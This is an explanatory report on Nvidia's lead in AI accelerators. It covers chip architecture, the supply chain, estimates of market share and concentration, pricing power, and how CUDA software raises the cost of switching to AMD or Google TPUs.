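# Nvidia's dominance in AI chips and the rise of alternative accelerators

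## What AI accelerators are, who supplies them, and how Nvidia came to lead

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the large matrix calculations used in artificial intelligence much faster than a general-purpose processor can. Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, designs most of the accelerators used to train and run advanced AI models. Its accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), programmable chips descended from those that drew video game graphics. AMD, an American rival, sells GPUs for the same work, and some of Nvidia's largest customers, including Google and Amazon, design their own accelerators. Building a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of these chips, and few companies can supply them.

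### Arithmetic, memory and links

A neural network consists largely of tables of numbers, called weights. To pass an input through one layer, the computer treats the input as a list of numbers, multiplies the list entry by entry with each column of that layer's table, and adds up each column's products. One layer of a large language model requires thousands of these sums, and none depends on the result of another. A general-purpose processor (CPU) has a small number of complex cores, which suit varied, step-by-step work. A GPU has thousands of simple cores that can all compute different sums at the same time.

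Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ operations but involves only about n² numbers, so the chip can use each number many times once it has fetched it. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter on Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) in the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, describes an accelerator as a core that multiplies matrices, attached to a stack of fast memory, with links to other chips. If the memory delivers numbers more slowly than the core can multiply them, the core sits idle.

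Nvidia's H100 has become a common unit for measuring AI computing capacity. SemiAnalysis' *Chip Specifications* lists its speed as 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and the speed of its 80 gigabytes of memory as 3.35 trillion bytes a second. The chip's core can therefore do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, and a calculation that does fewer on each byte leaves part of the core unused. This is why accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in which the manufacturer stacks memory chips and connects them to the processor over a very wide path. The path is 1,024 bits wide, compared with 64 bits for a CPU's ordinary memory, according to the Stanford CS149 lecture *Mapping AI Applications to the AI Datacenter* (2025).

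Large models do not fit on one chip, so their speed also depends on the links between chips. An H100 can send 450 gigabytes a second to the other seven GPUs in its server over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, but only 50 gigabytes a second to GPUs in other servers. Engineers therefore try to keep the heaviest traffic inside the server. Nvidia's switches let any GPU in a linked group reach any other in one hop. Google instead connects each TPU directly to four or six neighbours, which is cheaper and extends to very large groups, though data for a distant chip must pass through several others on the way.

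In their survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025) conclude that peak arithmetic speed is rarely the limiting factor by itself, and that data movement is often the main constraint. A competitor's chip that matches Nvidia's on arithmetic may therefore still perform much worse in use, because its memory, its links or the software that schedules data movement cannot keep the core busy.

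### Training and inference

Training creates a model from data. The computer runs examples through the network, measures the error, works backwards to find how each weight should change, and repeats this many times. Inference runs the finished model for users. For a language model, that means reading a prompt and producing an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

The two jobs strain different parts of the chip. When a chip passes B tokens together through a D by F table of weights, stored at two bytes each, it performs 2BDF operations. If B is small compared with D and F, it reads roughly 2DF bytes, nearly all of them weights, so it performs about B operations per byte. An H100 therefore needs around 295 tokens in the same pass before arithmetic, rather than memory, limits its speed. How To Scale Your Model's *All About Transformer Inference* derives a figure of 240 for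 one of Google's chips. Training easily exceeds this threshold because it passes very large batches of text through the weights at once. Reading a long prompt also exceeds it easily.

A model writes its answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before it. A single user therefore supplies only one token per pass, and the operator has to serve hundreds of users together to keep the core busy. This helps only in part. *What is your GPU*, an explainer from the Belgian chip research institute imec, points out that users can share the weights, but each has a separate store of intermediate results from the conversation so far (the "KV cache"), which the chip must also read. Serving more users together also makes each one wait longer. In a theoretical calculation for Llama 2-13B, a fairly small model, on eight Google chips, *How To Scale Your Model* gives one user a token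 every 5 milliseconds, or about 200 tokens a second. With eight users, the total rises to about 660 tokens a second, but each user waits 12 milliseconds per token.

Training needs far more memory than inference. According to the same textbook, inference with a 13-billion-parameter model takes 26 gigabytes for the weights, plus 6.7 gigabytes for each conversation of 8,192 tokens. A single H100 can hold that. Training the model might take 40 gigabytes for the weights, 100 gigabytes for the running statistics that guide each adjustment to the weights, and about 2.5 terabytes for intermediate results, which together would fill about 33 H100s.

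Frontier training, which produces the most capable models, uses tens of thousands of linked accelerators or more. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) describes the chips as working in synchronous parallel over very fast networks. Each chip handles its share of a step and then exchanges results with the others before the next step, so one slow chip or faulty link can hold up the rest. A newcomer to this market has to offer a chip that seldom fails and a network and software that work at enormous scale, and has to persuade a customer to risk a very expensive training run on them. For inference, a buyer can start by moving one model to a few servers, and can move it back if the results disappoint.

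The record of entrants loosely fits this. Reuther and colleagues note that the first two generations of Meta's in-house accelerator concentrate on inference, despite having "training" in their name. Intel cancelled its GPUs for training but kept selling GPUs for inference, though it did so at least partly to reduce overlap with Gaudi, a separate line of accelerators that it also kept. Inference, the easier market, is now also the larger one if Nvidia's *Annual Review* (2026) is right that it has overtaken training as the dominant workload.

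### From design to data centre

Nvidia designs its chips but owns no factory that makes them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures the processors for its Blackwell generation of GPUs, launched in 2024. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, and nearly every leading accelerator depends on it. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* puts the fabrication of the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from other companies. SK Hynix and Samsung make it in South Korea, as does Micron, a US company.

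Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one working unit. TSMC does most of this too, using a method called CoWoS. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that TSMC sets the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot make the connections dense enough. By the end of 2025, memory accounted for about two-thirds of what the four leading American designers spent on chip components.

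Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai (Foxconn) and Wistron assemble the packaged chips into servers. In Nvidia's flagship Blackwell system, 72 GPUs and 36 of the company's own CPUs share one liquid-cooled rack. The buyers are mostly the hyperscalers, the largest owners of clouds and data centres: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Smaller clouds that specialise in AI, such as CoreWeave, also buy in bulk. AI developers like OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from these companies, so the organisation that trains a model often did not buy the chips.

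TSMC also makes Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and AMD's recent GPUs, so these companies compete with Nvidia for manufacturing capacity as well as for customers.

Nvidia's rivals fall into two commercial types. Merchant vendors, such as AMD and Intel, sell chips to anyone, as Nvidia does. Other companies design chips mainly for their own data centres, or have another firm design them. The industry calls these custom chips, or application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), and one example is Trainium, designed by Amazon's subsidiary Annapurna Labs. A merchant vendor must win each sale and make its chip work with other people's software. A company with a custom chip is its own first customer and can tune the chip to a few known workloads, but it needs enough of that work to recover the cost of designing it.

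The line between companies that supply accelerators and cloud companies that design their own is blurry. Google's cloud customers can rent its TPUs, and Nvidia's list of competitors includes the Chinese company Huawei as both a supplier of accelerators and a cloud company with an internal design team. Designing a chip also doesn't end a company's dependence on Nvidia. Nvidia lists Amazon and Google as competitors and reports in the same document that both have announced major expansions of their Nvidia GPU capacity through 2027.

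### How Nvidia came to lead

Jensen Huang founded Nvidia with two partners in 1993 and ran it until his resignation, which *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (Koh, 2026) reported in November. Its early business was graphics for personal computers. Nvidia says it invented the GPU in 1999, the year of its GeForce 256 card, but this somewhat overstates its role. *How Did We Ever Live without GPUs?*, by the graphics analyst Peddie (2017), traces programmable graphics chips back to the 1980s and credits 3Dlabs with the first use of the term "GPU". A more important development for AI came in 2001, when Nvidia introduced programmable shaders with the GeForce 3. *The Evolution of Shaders* (Peddie, 2025) describes how these small programs let game developers change how the chip computed an image.

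Scientists saw that they could use this hardware for their own calculations. Dally, Keckler and Kirk (2021), in a history written from inside Nvidia, describe how researchers disguised their calculations as shading problems so that a graphics chip would run them. This was a clumsy way to program, so Nvidia introduced CUDA in 2006 and released it the following year. This proprietary platform let programmers write general calculations for the GPU directly. CUDA ran on ordinary gaming cards, so a university laboratory could try it cheaply.

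Jon Peddie Research's *The Evolution to AI GPUs* describes a small but growing group who trained neural networks with CUDA between 2006 and 2012. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with AlexNet, a neural network they had trained on two Nvidia GeForce cards. Other researchers adopted both the method and the hardware, and in 2017 Nvidia began building dedicated matrix-multiplication units into its GPUs.

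By then two economic forces favoured Nvidia. One was a network effect, in which a platform becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it or write software for it. Every researcher who published CUDA code made CUDA more useful to the next one, and Nvidia's management calls the result a "developer flywheel".

A switching cost is what a buyer must spend or risk to move from one platform to another. A company with years of CUDA code would have to rewrite and retest its software, and the new version might run more slowly. Koh's claim that a firm that builds on CUDA ties its entire codebase to Nvidia is too strong for teams that work mainly in frameworks such as PyTorch, where researchers write models without programming the chip directly.

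Nvidia still lacked much of the equipment that joins servers into a large cluster. In March 2019 it agreed to buy Mellanox, an Israeli-American maker of fast networking hardware that was already common in supercomputers. It completed the purchase in April 2020. Latham & Watkins (2020), the law firm that advised Mellanox, put the deal's value at $7 billion. Nvidia could then sell the connections between servers as well as the chips inside them. Training large language models depends heavily on those connections, but Nvidia bought Mellanox more than two years before most people had heard of such models.

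After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, companies began looking for accelerators. Nvidia had a chip in production, a network to go with it and many programmers who knew its tools, but it could not make enough chips. In July 2023, Patel, Xie and Wong (2023) identified TSMC's packaging capacity as the main limit in *AI Expansion* and expected the GPU shortage to last until the middle of 2024. Nvidia's earnings still rose. The Henry Fund (2025), a student-run investment fund at the University of Iowa, records earnings of $0.18 per share for the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 and $1.21 for the next. This jump somewhat overstates the growth, because earnings had fallen by more than half in the first of those years. Compared with the year before the slump, earnings had roughly tripled.

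## How concentrated the market is, and why the measures disagree

Nvidia has kept growing since the shortage of 2023. For the quarter to 25 October 2026, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion, 103% more than a year earlier, with $107.6 billion of it from data centres. Published estimates of its market share range from about 60% to over 85%. At the low end, Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) puts Nvidia at about three-fifths of AI computing power. The high estimates usually measure money rather than computing power, or leave out custom chips such as Google's TPUs.

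### Chips, computing power and money

Two products show how far the measures can diverge. Amazon announced in February 2026 that it had over 1.4 million of its Trainium2 chips, and Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI, which collects such disclosures, rates a Trainium2 as about two-thirds as powerful as Nvidia's H100, while a Blackwell GPU in one of Nvidia's rack systems has roughly 2.5 times the H100's peak 8-bit speed. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that each Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000, and the middle of its own price range for the Blackwell GPU is about $37,000.

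| Measure | Trainium2 | Blackwell | Trainium2's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.4 million | 3 million | 32% |
| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | 0.9 million | 7.5 million | 11% |
| Money | $5.6 billion | $111 billion | 5% |

Amazon's share of the pair drops from about a third to a twentieth, even though every row covers the same chips. A chip count treats small and large chips alike, while a monetary total includes the seller's profit. The count also depends on what qualifies as one chip. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put the Blackwell figure at 6 million GPUs because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately.

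Computing power is the best of the three measures for most questions about AI, since it comes closest to what a developer can train or run. Money is more useful for judging how much buyers will pay Nvidia when they have other options.

### How Epoch AI estimates sales

Accelerator companies rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers. For Nvidia, it starts with data-centre revenue and subtracts networking equipment, which has made up 15% to 20% of that revenue in recent years. It splits the remainder between chip generations, using remarks from Nvidia's earnings calls, and divides each part by an estimated average price. In the quarter to January 2025, for example, Nvidia's Blackwell revenue was $11 billion. At $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU, that is 260,000 to 330,000 GPUs.

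The price is the least certain figure because Nvidia has published few list prices since 2020, and press and analyst reports for the H100 ranged from about $20,000 to $40,000. Huang said that Nvidia had earned $100 billion from 4 million GPUs of the Hopper generation (the H100 and its successor, the H200), or $25,000 each. Epoch AI estimates from Nvidia's accounts that Hopper earned about $126 billion, or closer to $30,000 per GPU. The gap may come partly from rounding and partly from the servers that Nvidia sells around some of its chips.

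Huang's disclosures also provide a check on Epoch AI's whole method. Its model estimates 4.3 million Hopper GPUs by October 2025, about 8% more than the 4 million Huang reported, and 2.54 million Blackwell GPUs, about 15% fewer than his 3 million. That is good agreement for an estimate built from revenue and press reports.

The other companies' chips are harder to count. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, a chip company that turns Google's designs into finished products, so Epoch AI estimates their number from Broadcom's reported AI revenue and a model of what each TPU costs. For Huawei, it combines analysts' counts, which range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips for 2025. Its first estimate for Amazon's Trainium2, in January 2026, was 2.5 million chips. A month later Amazon disclosed the figure of 1.4 million, and Epoch AI adopted it.

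Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts all these counts into H100-equivalents. It multiplies the number of chips by the ratio of each chip's peak 8-bit speed to the H100's, so a million of Google's v7 TPUs, each about 2.3 times as fast, count as about 2.3 million H100s. In most of its 90% confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower. The intervals don't include the error from the conversion itself, which arises because peak speed doesn't reflect how memory, interconnects and software limit performance in use.

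### The newest shares

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which uses ownership data through the end of 2025, estimates that Google holds around 5 million H100-equivalents. That is roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. TPUs make up almost 4 million of Google's 5 million, or just under 20% of world capacity (about 15% to 23% across Epoch AI's interval). Amazon's Trainium2 chips add nearly 5%.

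Nvidia, AMD and Huawei share the remaining three-quarters. Chinese companies own just over 5% of world capacity, counting their Nvidia and AMD chips as well as Huawei's. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's accelerators to Chinese customers, so Huawei's share must be smaller than that. AMD has a few per cent, which leaves Nvidia with roughly two-thirds. *Hindustan Times* gave a lower figure of three-fifths in November 2026, but the difference is small compared with the error in the estimates and does not establish a decline.

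These are shares of all the capacity the companies have shipped since tracking began. A rival that suddenly won half of this year's sales would still have a much smaller share of the total, so the measure responds slowly. Revenue growth does not measure Nvidia's share of current sales either. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, raised the company's forecast of revenue growth for the fiscal year to January 2028 from 70% to 75%. Nvidia could meet that forecast and still lose share if its rivals grew faster.

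Leaving out custom chips greatly increases Nvidia's measured share. Suppose Nvidia has 65% of computing power, Google's TPUs 18% and Amazon's chips 5%, all of which fit the estimates above. Without the TPUs and Amazon's chips, the market shrinks to 77% of its former size and Nvidia's share rises to 84%. An analyst who counts only merchant vendors can thus report a share almost 20 points higher from the same data.

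Nvidia's share is higher still when measured by spending. Its data-centre revenue for the fiscal year to January 2026 was $193.7 billion, of which roughly $160 billion came from computing hardware if networking kept its usual share. Google spent $12–13 billion on TPUs in 2025. The 1.1 million or so Trainium2 chips that Amazon received that year would have cost about $4.4 billion, based on SemiAnalysis' cost estimate. Nvidia accounts for about 90% of this spending, and including AMD and Huawei would lower that share somewhat. Estimates of 86% by revenue and 65% by computing power can both be right.

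### Distortions in the data

A chart of Epoch AI's data shows Nvidia with 100% of capacity in 2022 and a falling share afterwards. Part of the fall comes from gaps in the data, which begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other companies. Google was already using TPUs in 2022, and Amazon had its own accelerators before 2024. Each time Epoch AI adds a company, Nvidia's share drops, whether or not that company sold more chips than before. Comparisons are safer from 2024 onwards, which is also where Epoch AI starts its chart of how much of the world's capacity the hyperscalers own.

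Some omissions inflate Nvidia's estimated share. Epoch AI does not track the accelerators that Meta designs with Broadcom, although Meta spent about $987 million with Broadcom in 2024. It also left Amazon's newer Trainium3 chip out of its 2025 estimates because it had too little evidence of volumes. Both gaps are small compared with Nvidia's sales, but they will matter more if volumes of these chips grow.

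Comparisons of spending are also skewed, because they count Nvidia's profit but not Google's. Epoch AI values an Nvidia GPU at what the customer pays Nvidia, which includes Nvidia's profit. It values a TPU at what Google pays Broadcom, which includes Broadcom's profit but none for Google, because Google does not charge itself for its own design. Nvidia's share of spending would therefore be higher than its share of capacity even if the chips were equally efficient.

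Broadcom's gross margin on TPUs is about 60%, so a chip that costs it $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. At a 75% margin, close to Nvidia's, the same chip would sell for $4,000. With that margin, Google's TPU bill for 2025 would rise from about $12.5 billion to about $20 billion, and Nvidia's share of the spending calculated above would fall from 90% to roughly 87%.

Most of the gap between 87% and two-thirds remains. Part of it exists because capacity accumulates over several years, while the spending figure covers only one. The rest exists because some chips provide more computing power per dollar. A v7 TPU costs Google around $12,000, or about $5,200 per H100-equivalent, while a Blackwell GPU costs $37,000, or nearly $15,000 per H100-equivalent.

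Once outside customers such as Anthropic buy TPUs, Epoch AI plans to value the chips at the average price all customers pay. That average will probably be higher than the price Google pays, so Nvidia's measured share of spending would drop even if the number of chips stayed the same.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) adds up the squares of all firms' market shares, in percent. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a market with one very large firm scores high even if it has many small rivals. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applies the index to each layer of the AI supply chain and notes that US antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

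By computing power, Nvidia has 65% of the market and Google has 18%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index sums the squares of each company's share, and these two contribute 4,225 and 324, for a total of 4,549. The other 17% of the market could add at most 289, if one company held all of it. By revenue, Nvidia's 86% share alone adds 7,396. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would be just as concentrated, which is about 2.2 for 4,549 and about 1.4 for 7,396.

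The choice of measure matters much less than it seemed to, because both results are far above the 1,800 threshold. A 60% share alone would give 3,600, and Nvidia's share would have to fall below about 42% before its square alone dropped under 1,800. For comparison, Akimitsu finds 1,410 for cloud platforms and about 1,150 for the use of frontier models. The markets for some accelerator inputs are at least as concentrated as the accelerator market, with 4,174 for high-bandwidth memory and 8,100 for advanced packaging.

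Whether Google's 18% belongs in the calculation depends on the buyer. Through 2025 a company could rent TPUs from Google's cloud but could not buy them for its own data centre. TPUs were therefore outside the market for companies that wanted to own their accelerators, and the 84% share was the relevant one. Companies willing to rent had a real alternative in TPUs, provided that their software would run on them. Akimitsu argues more generally that a concentration figure is informative when the analyst sets the market's boundary where substitution becomes hard.

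A high HHI also doesn't show why a market is concentrated. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's argument that concentration can rise because an efficient firm wins customers from weaker ones, so concentration alone is not a reliable measure of market power. Market power here means the ability to keep prices above the competitive level for a long time. Looking for it requires comparing prices with costs.

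### Prices, costs and the Lerner index

The usual tool for that comparison is the Lerner index, defined as

L = (P − MC) / P,

where P is the price and MC the marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Under perfect competition rivals undercut one another until price equals marginal cost, and L is zero. The closer L is to 1, the more of the price is markup.

Epoch AI estimates that a B200, the first flagship of the Blackwell generation, costs about $6,400 to produce. Huang said in March 2024 that the chip would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. If production cost is used as an estimate of marginal cost, L is (30,000 − 6,400) / 30,000, or 0.79, at the lower price and 0.84 at the higher. Epoch AI's range for the production cost is $5,700 to $7,300, which widens the range for L to 0.76–0.86.

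Economic theory links the index to how customers respond to price. A profit-maximising firm expands output until the revenue from one more unit equals the cost of making it. That revenue is P(1 − 1/ε), where ε is the percentage of sales the firm loses when it raises its price by 1%. Setting this equal to MC and rearranging gives L = 1/ε. An index of 0.79 therefore implies that Nvidia would lose only about 1.3% of its sales after a 1% price rise, which would mean its customers had few good substitutes.

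That inference assumes that Nvidia could make as many chips as it wanted to sell, but for much of this period it could not. When supply is fixed and buyers want more, the price rises until demand matches supply, even if many small firms own the chips. The production cost also leaves out the value of a scarce slot on TSMC's packaging line. By using a slot for a B200, Nvidia gives up the profit on whatever else it could have made there, and an economist would count that lost profit as part of marginal cost. Some of the 0.79 is therefore a return on scarcity. Nvidia may have added to that scarcity for its rivals by reserving capacity long in advance, so the two explanations are not fully separate.

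The cost and price figures also have weaknesses. The $6,400 bill of materials covers the processor, memory and packaging but not the software, support and engineering help that buyers also receive. The $30,000 to $40,000 price was announced before Nvidia shipped the chip, and large customers pay less than average. Epoch AI also derives a second price of $25,000 to $32,000 from the production cost by assuming a gross margin of 75% to 80%, so putting that price into the Lerner formula would only return the assumed margin.

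Nvidia's gross margin can be calculated from its accounts, without guesswork about individual chips. It is revenue minus the cost of goods sold, as a percentage of revenue, and was 74.8% for the quarter to October 2026. This resembles the Lerner index but uses average cost instead of marginal cost, and it covers the whole company, including networking, CPUs and gaming cards. It also excludes research spending, so a company that spends heavily on design and little on each copy, like a software or drug company, needs a high gross margin just to recover its investment.

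However, research spending explains only a small part of Nvidia's margin. Operating expenses, which include research, were $9.2 billion in the quarter, or 8% of revenue. After paying them, Nvidia had $77.5 billion in operating income, or 67% of revenue. A company facing close competitors would struggle to keep two-thirds of its sales as profit while its revenue doubled. The operating margin is better evidence of pricing power than the gross margin, though it also reflects both lasting pricing power and profits from a shortage.

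Changes in the margin are just as easy to misread. Nvidia expects a gross margin of 71% to 72% in the quarter ending in January 2027, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs have led the company to revise its pricing. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) mentions memory costs and the growing complexity of Nvidia's systems.

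Higher costs alone could produce a fall of that size. If Nvidia sells a product for $100 that costs it $25.20, its margin is 74.8%. If the cost then rises by $4.60 and Nvidia raises the price by the same amount, it still earns $74.80 on each sale, but its margin falls to 71.5%. The lower margin would look like a weaker market position, even though Nvidia had passed the whole cost increase on to its customers.

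### Concentration among buyers

A few companies also dominate the buying side. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. That includes their custom chips.

Their share of Nvidia's sales is somewhat smaller. Customers that Nvidia classes as "Hyperscale" accounted for $60.1 billion, or 56%, of its $107.6 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026. The split appears in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automatically generated summary of Nvidia's filing. Revenue from the remaining customers, which were AI clouds, industry and other enterprises, almost tripled in a year to $47.5 billion.

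Nvidia has already changed which customers it counts as hyperscale. It first divided data-centre sales into these two groups in the quarter to April 2026, when it reorganised its revenue reporting (Our World in Data, 2026). It originally reported $37.9 billion from hyperscale customers for that quarter, or 50% of data-centre revenue. Three months later it moved one customer into the group, citing a change in that customer's business model, and revised the figure to $43.1 billion, or 57%. The same move raised the share for the quarter to January 2026 from 54% to 68%. Nvidia did not name the customer, so its hyperscale group may now include a company outside the five that Epoch AI counts.

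In the revised series, the hyperscale share of data-centre revenue rose from 48% in the quarter to April 2024 to 69% in the quarter to October 2025, then fell to 56% a year later. Epoch AI's ownership figures end near that peak. If smaller clouds and enterprises have kept installing what they bought in 2026, the hyperscalers' 71% share of world capacity may have stopped rising or begun to fall, unless their own custom chips have made up the difference.

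Epoch AI also estimates that, for most of 2025, Microsoft contributed about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Meta 13%, Amazon and Google 9% each, and Oracle 7% to 8%. Epoch AI based the figures for the first four on analysts' estimates for 2024, which it adjusted to fit Nvidia's statements and the companies' capital spending. The split between Amazon and Google is especially uncertain because both also spend heavily on their own chips.

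The squares of these five shares add up to only about 830, so Nvidia's customers are much less concentrated than the market in which they buy. Most of them depend on Nvidia more than Nvidia depends on any one of them. Their size brings some bargaining power, but the discount is modest for customers that spend tens of billions of dollars a year. SemiAnalysis estimates that a hyperscaler pays $3.2 million for a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs and a smaller AI cloud pays $3.5 million, a difference of less than a tenth.

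One direct customer accounted for 22% of Nvidia's total revenue in the fiscal year to January 2026, or about $47 billion, according to the company's annual filing. Direct customers include distributors and manufacturers that build servers for others, as well as cloud companies. That customer may therefore be a company that assembles servers for several hyperscalers, so the 22% figure is weak evidence of who ultimately uses the chips.

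### Who trains on what

Shares of the whole market combine chips used for training and inference, and the largest AI developers with thousands of smaller customers. Blackwood points out that Nvidia does not report training and inference revenue separately. No published share covers frontier training alone, so the best available approach is to examine the leading developers one at a time.

Google is the clearest exception to Nvidia's lead. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, trains and runs models on TPUs, which make up about four-fifths of Google's computing capacity. Anthropic uses chips from three suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that the two largest data centres Amazon has built for Anthropic held about 1 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to nearly 700,000 H100s. It guesses that Anthropic uses 60% to 90% of all Trainium2 chips. Anthropic also rents chips from Google and,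 according to TechPowerUp's text of Nvidia's results, is expanding its access to Nvidia GPUs through cloud providers.

OpenAI, Meta and xAI (now owned by SpaceX) appear to depend mainly on Nvidia. For OpenAI, this is an inference from its suppliers, since most of its capacity comes from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Nvidia supplies most of Microsoft's and Oracle's AI computing power. Meta plans to use Nvidia's Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, for both training and inference.

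Frontier training is probably less concentrated than the market as a whole. A few developers get very large numbers of custom chips, while most smaller customers have neither a chip of their own nor a supplier willing to build data centres around one for them. Two of the five leading American developers have substantial capacity that does not come from Nvidia. But the evidence is thin, because most of it concerns which chips a developer can use, not how it divides them between training and inference. The alternatives also depend on very few relationships. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic is the only large outside user of Trainium2, so a change of plan at that one company could considerably change how concentrated frontier training is.

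| Developer | Main accelerators linked to training | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Google TPUs | Epoch AI lists training and inference as uses |
| Anthropic | Amazon Trainium, Google TPUs, Nvidia GPUs | Capacity rented from Amazon, Google and other clouds; division by use unknown |
| OpenAI | Nvidia GPUs | Inferred from the chips its main cloud suppliers own |
| Meta | Nvidia GPUs | TechPowerUp gives training as a planned use; Meta also buys AMD GPUs |
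| xAI | Nvidia GPUs | Epoch AI estimates its holdings from data-centre capacity |
| Chinese developers, as a group | Nvidia GPUs, Huawei Ascend | Epoch AI estimates purchases for the country, without a split by developer |

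## Software and the cost of leaving Nvidia's platform

Buyers keep paying Nvidia's prices partly because their software already runs on its chips. The cost of moving to other chips depends on how much of that software is specific to Nvidia. Many models contain less Nvidia-specific code than one would expect from the reputation of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

### The layers between a model and a chip

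AI software forms a stack in which each level calls the one below it. The top level is the model code, which describes the network's layers and how they connect. Researchers usually write it in Python with a framework such as PyTorch, which began at Meta, or Google's JAX. A typical line tells the framework to multiply two matrices without specifying which chip will do it.

Below the framework, a compiler can merge several operations into one and generate code for a particular chip. For common operations, the framework can instead call a library that specialists have tuned. Nvidia's libraries include cuBLAS for matrix multiplication, cuDNN for other neural network operations and NCCL for moving data between GPUs. A library consists mostly of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on the accelerator. At the lowest level, the driver loads the kernels onto the chip and manages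 its memory.

| Layer | Nvidia GPU | AMD GPU | Google TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model code | PyTorch or JAX | Mostly unchanged | JAX mostly unchanged; PyTorch needs some changes |
| Framework | Standard build | Build for ROCm, AMD's platform | JAX, or PyTorch with a TPU back end |
| Compiler | Triton or XLA | Triton or XLA, with AMD back ends | XLA |
| Libraries | cuBLAS, cuDNN, NCCL | hipBLASLt, MIOpen, RCCL | XLA generates most operations itself |
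| Hand-written kernels | CUDA, Triton, CuTe DSL | HIP, Triton, FlyDSL | Pallas |
| Driver | Nvidia's | AMD's | Google's |

CUDA includes Nvidia's libraries, its language for writing kernels, and the tools for compiling and debugging them. A team that works in PyTorch starts to depend on Nvidia when it writes its own CUDA kernels or builds on Nvidia software that has no equivalent elsewhere.

Some of that software cannot be ported. Sereda, Bartan and colleagues (2026) found in *KForge* that some of the most heavily used kernels in TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's software for running language models, are distributed only as compiled files. These include attention kernels. A rival has to write replacements from scratch.

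Large companies often have the most custom code. Meta uses a mix of Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs and its own chips to cut costs and avoid lock-in, but *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the company's long history of Nvidia-specific work as an obstacle.

### One operation on three chips

Attention, the operation by which a language model relates each token to the others, shows where the rewriting falls. For every token the model computes three lists of numbers, called the query, key and value, and stacks them into matrices Q, K and V. The output is

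softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V,

where d is the length of each query. QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of tokens, and the softmax function turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1.

A sequence of 8,192 tokens produces 8,192², or about 67 million, attention scores. At two bytes each, they fill 134 megabytes, and a model computes a separate set for each of the dozens of attention heads in every layer. A chip that wrote all the scores to memory and read them back would spend much of its time waiting for data. FlashAttention avoids this by processing the keys and values in small blocks and keeping the scores on the chip. Softmax needs the total of a whole row, so the kernel keeps a running total and the largest score so far, m. When a block contains a larger score, m′, the kernel multiplies its earlier totals by e^(m − m′). The result is the same as processing the whole row at once.

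In PyTorch, attention is one function call. On an Nvidia GPU, PyTorch passes the call to a tuned kernel, which loads blocks of data into memory shared by many threads and multiplies them with large matrix instructions. Those instructions changed between the Hopper and Blackwell generations, so even programmers who stayed with Nvidia had to write a new attention kernel to get full speed.

Model code can stay the same on an AMD GPU, and AMD's build of PyTorch even keeps "cuda" as the device name. The kernel needs a different design, although the chips have similar specifications. *AMD GPUs go brrr* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory, lists 2.5 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second for AMD's MI355X and 2.2 quadrillion for Nvidia's B200, with the same memory speed. A fast AMD kernel relies on small matrix instructions and on registers, the storage closest to the arithmetic units,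 rather than on shared memory and large instructions. Programmers also have to work around undocumented behaviour in the instructions that move data.

CUDA kernels can't run on a TPU because it has no GPU threads. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* classes the TPU as a systolic-array accelerator, meaning that numbers flow in a fixed rhythm through a grid of multiplying units. Google's XLA compiler takes the whole computation and plans how to feed the grid. XLA can compile attention directly from the formula, but for the best speed engineers write a kernel in Pallas, Google's kernel language. They can reuse the mathematics of FlashAttention but none of its CUDA code. PyTorch model code may also need changes, because XLA compiles for arrays of fixed size and must recompile when the sizes change.

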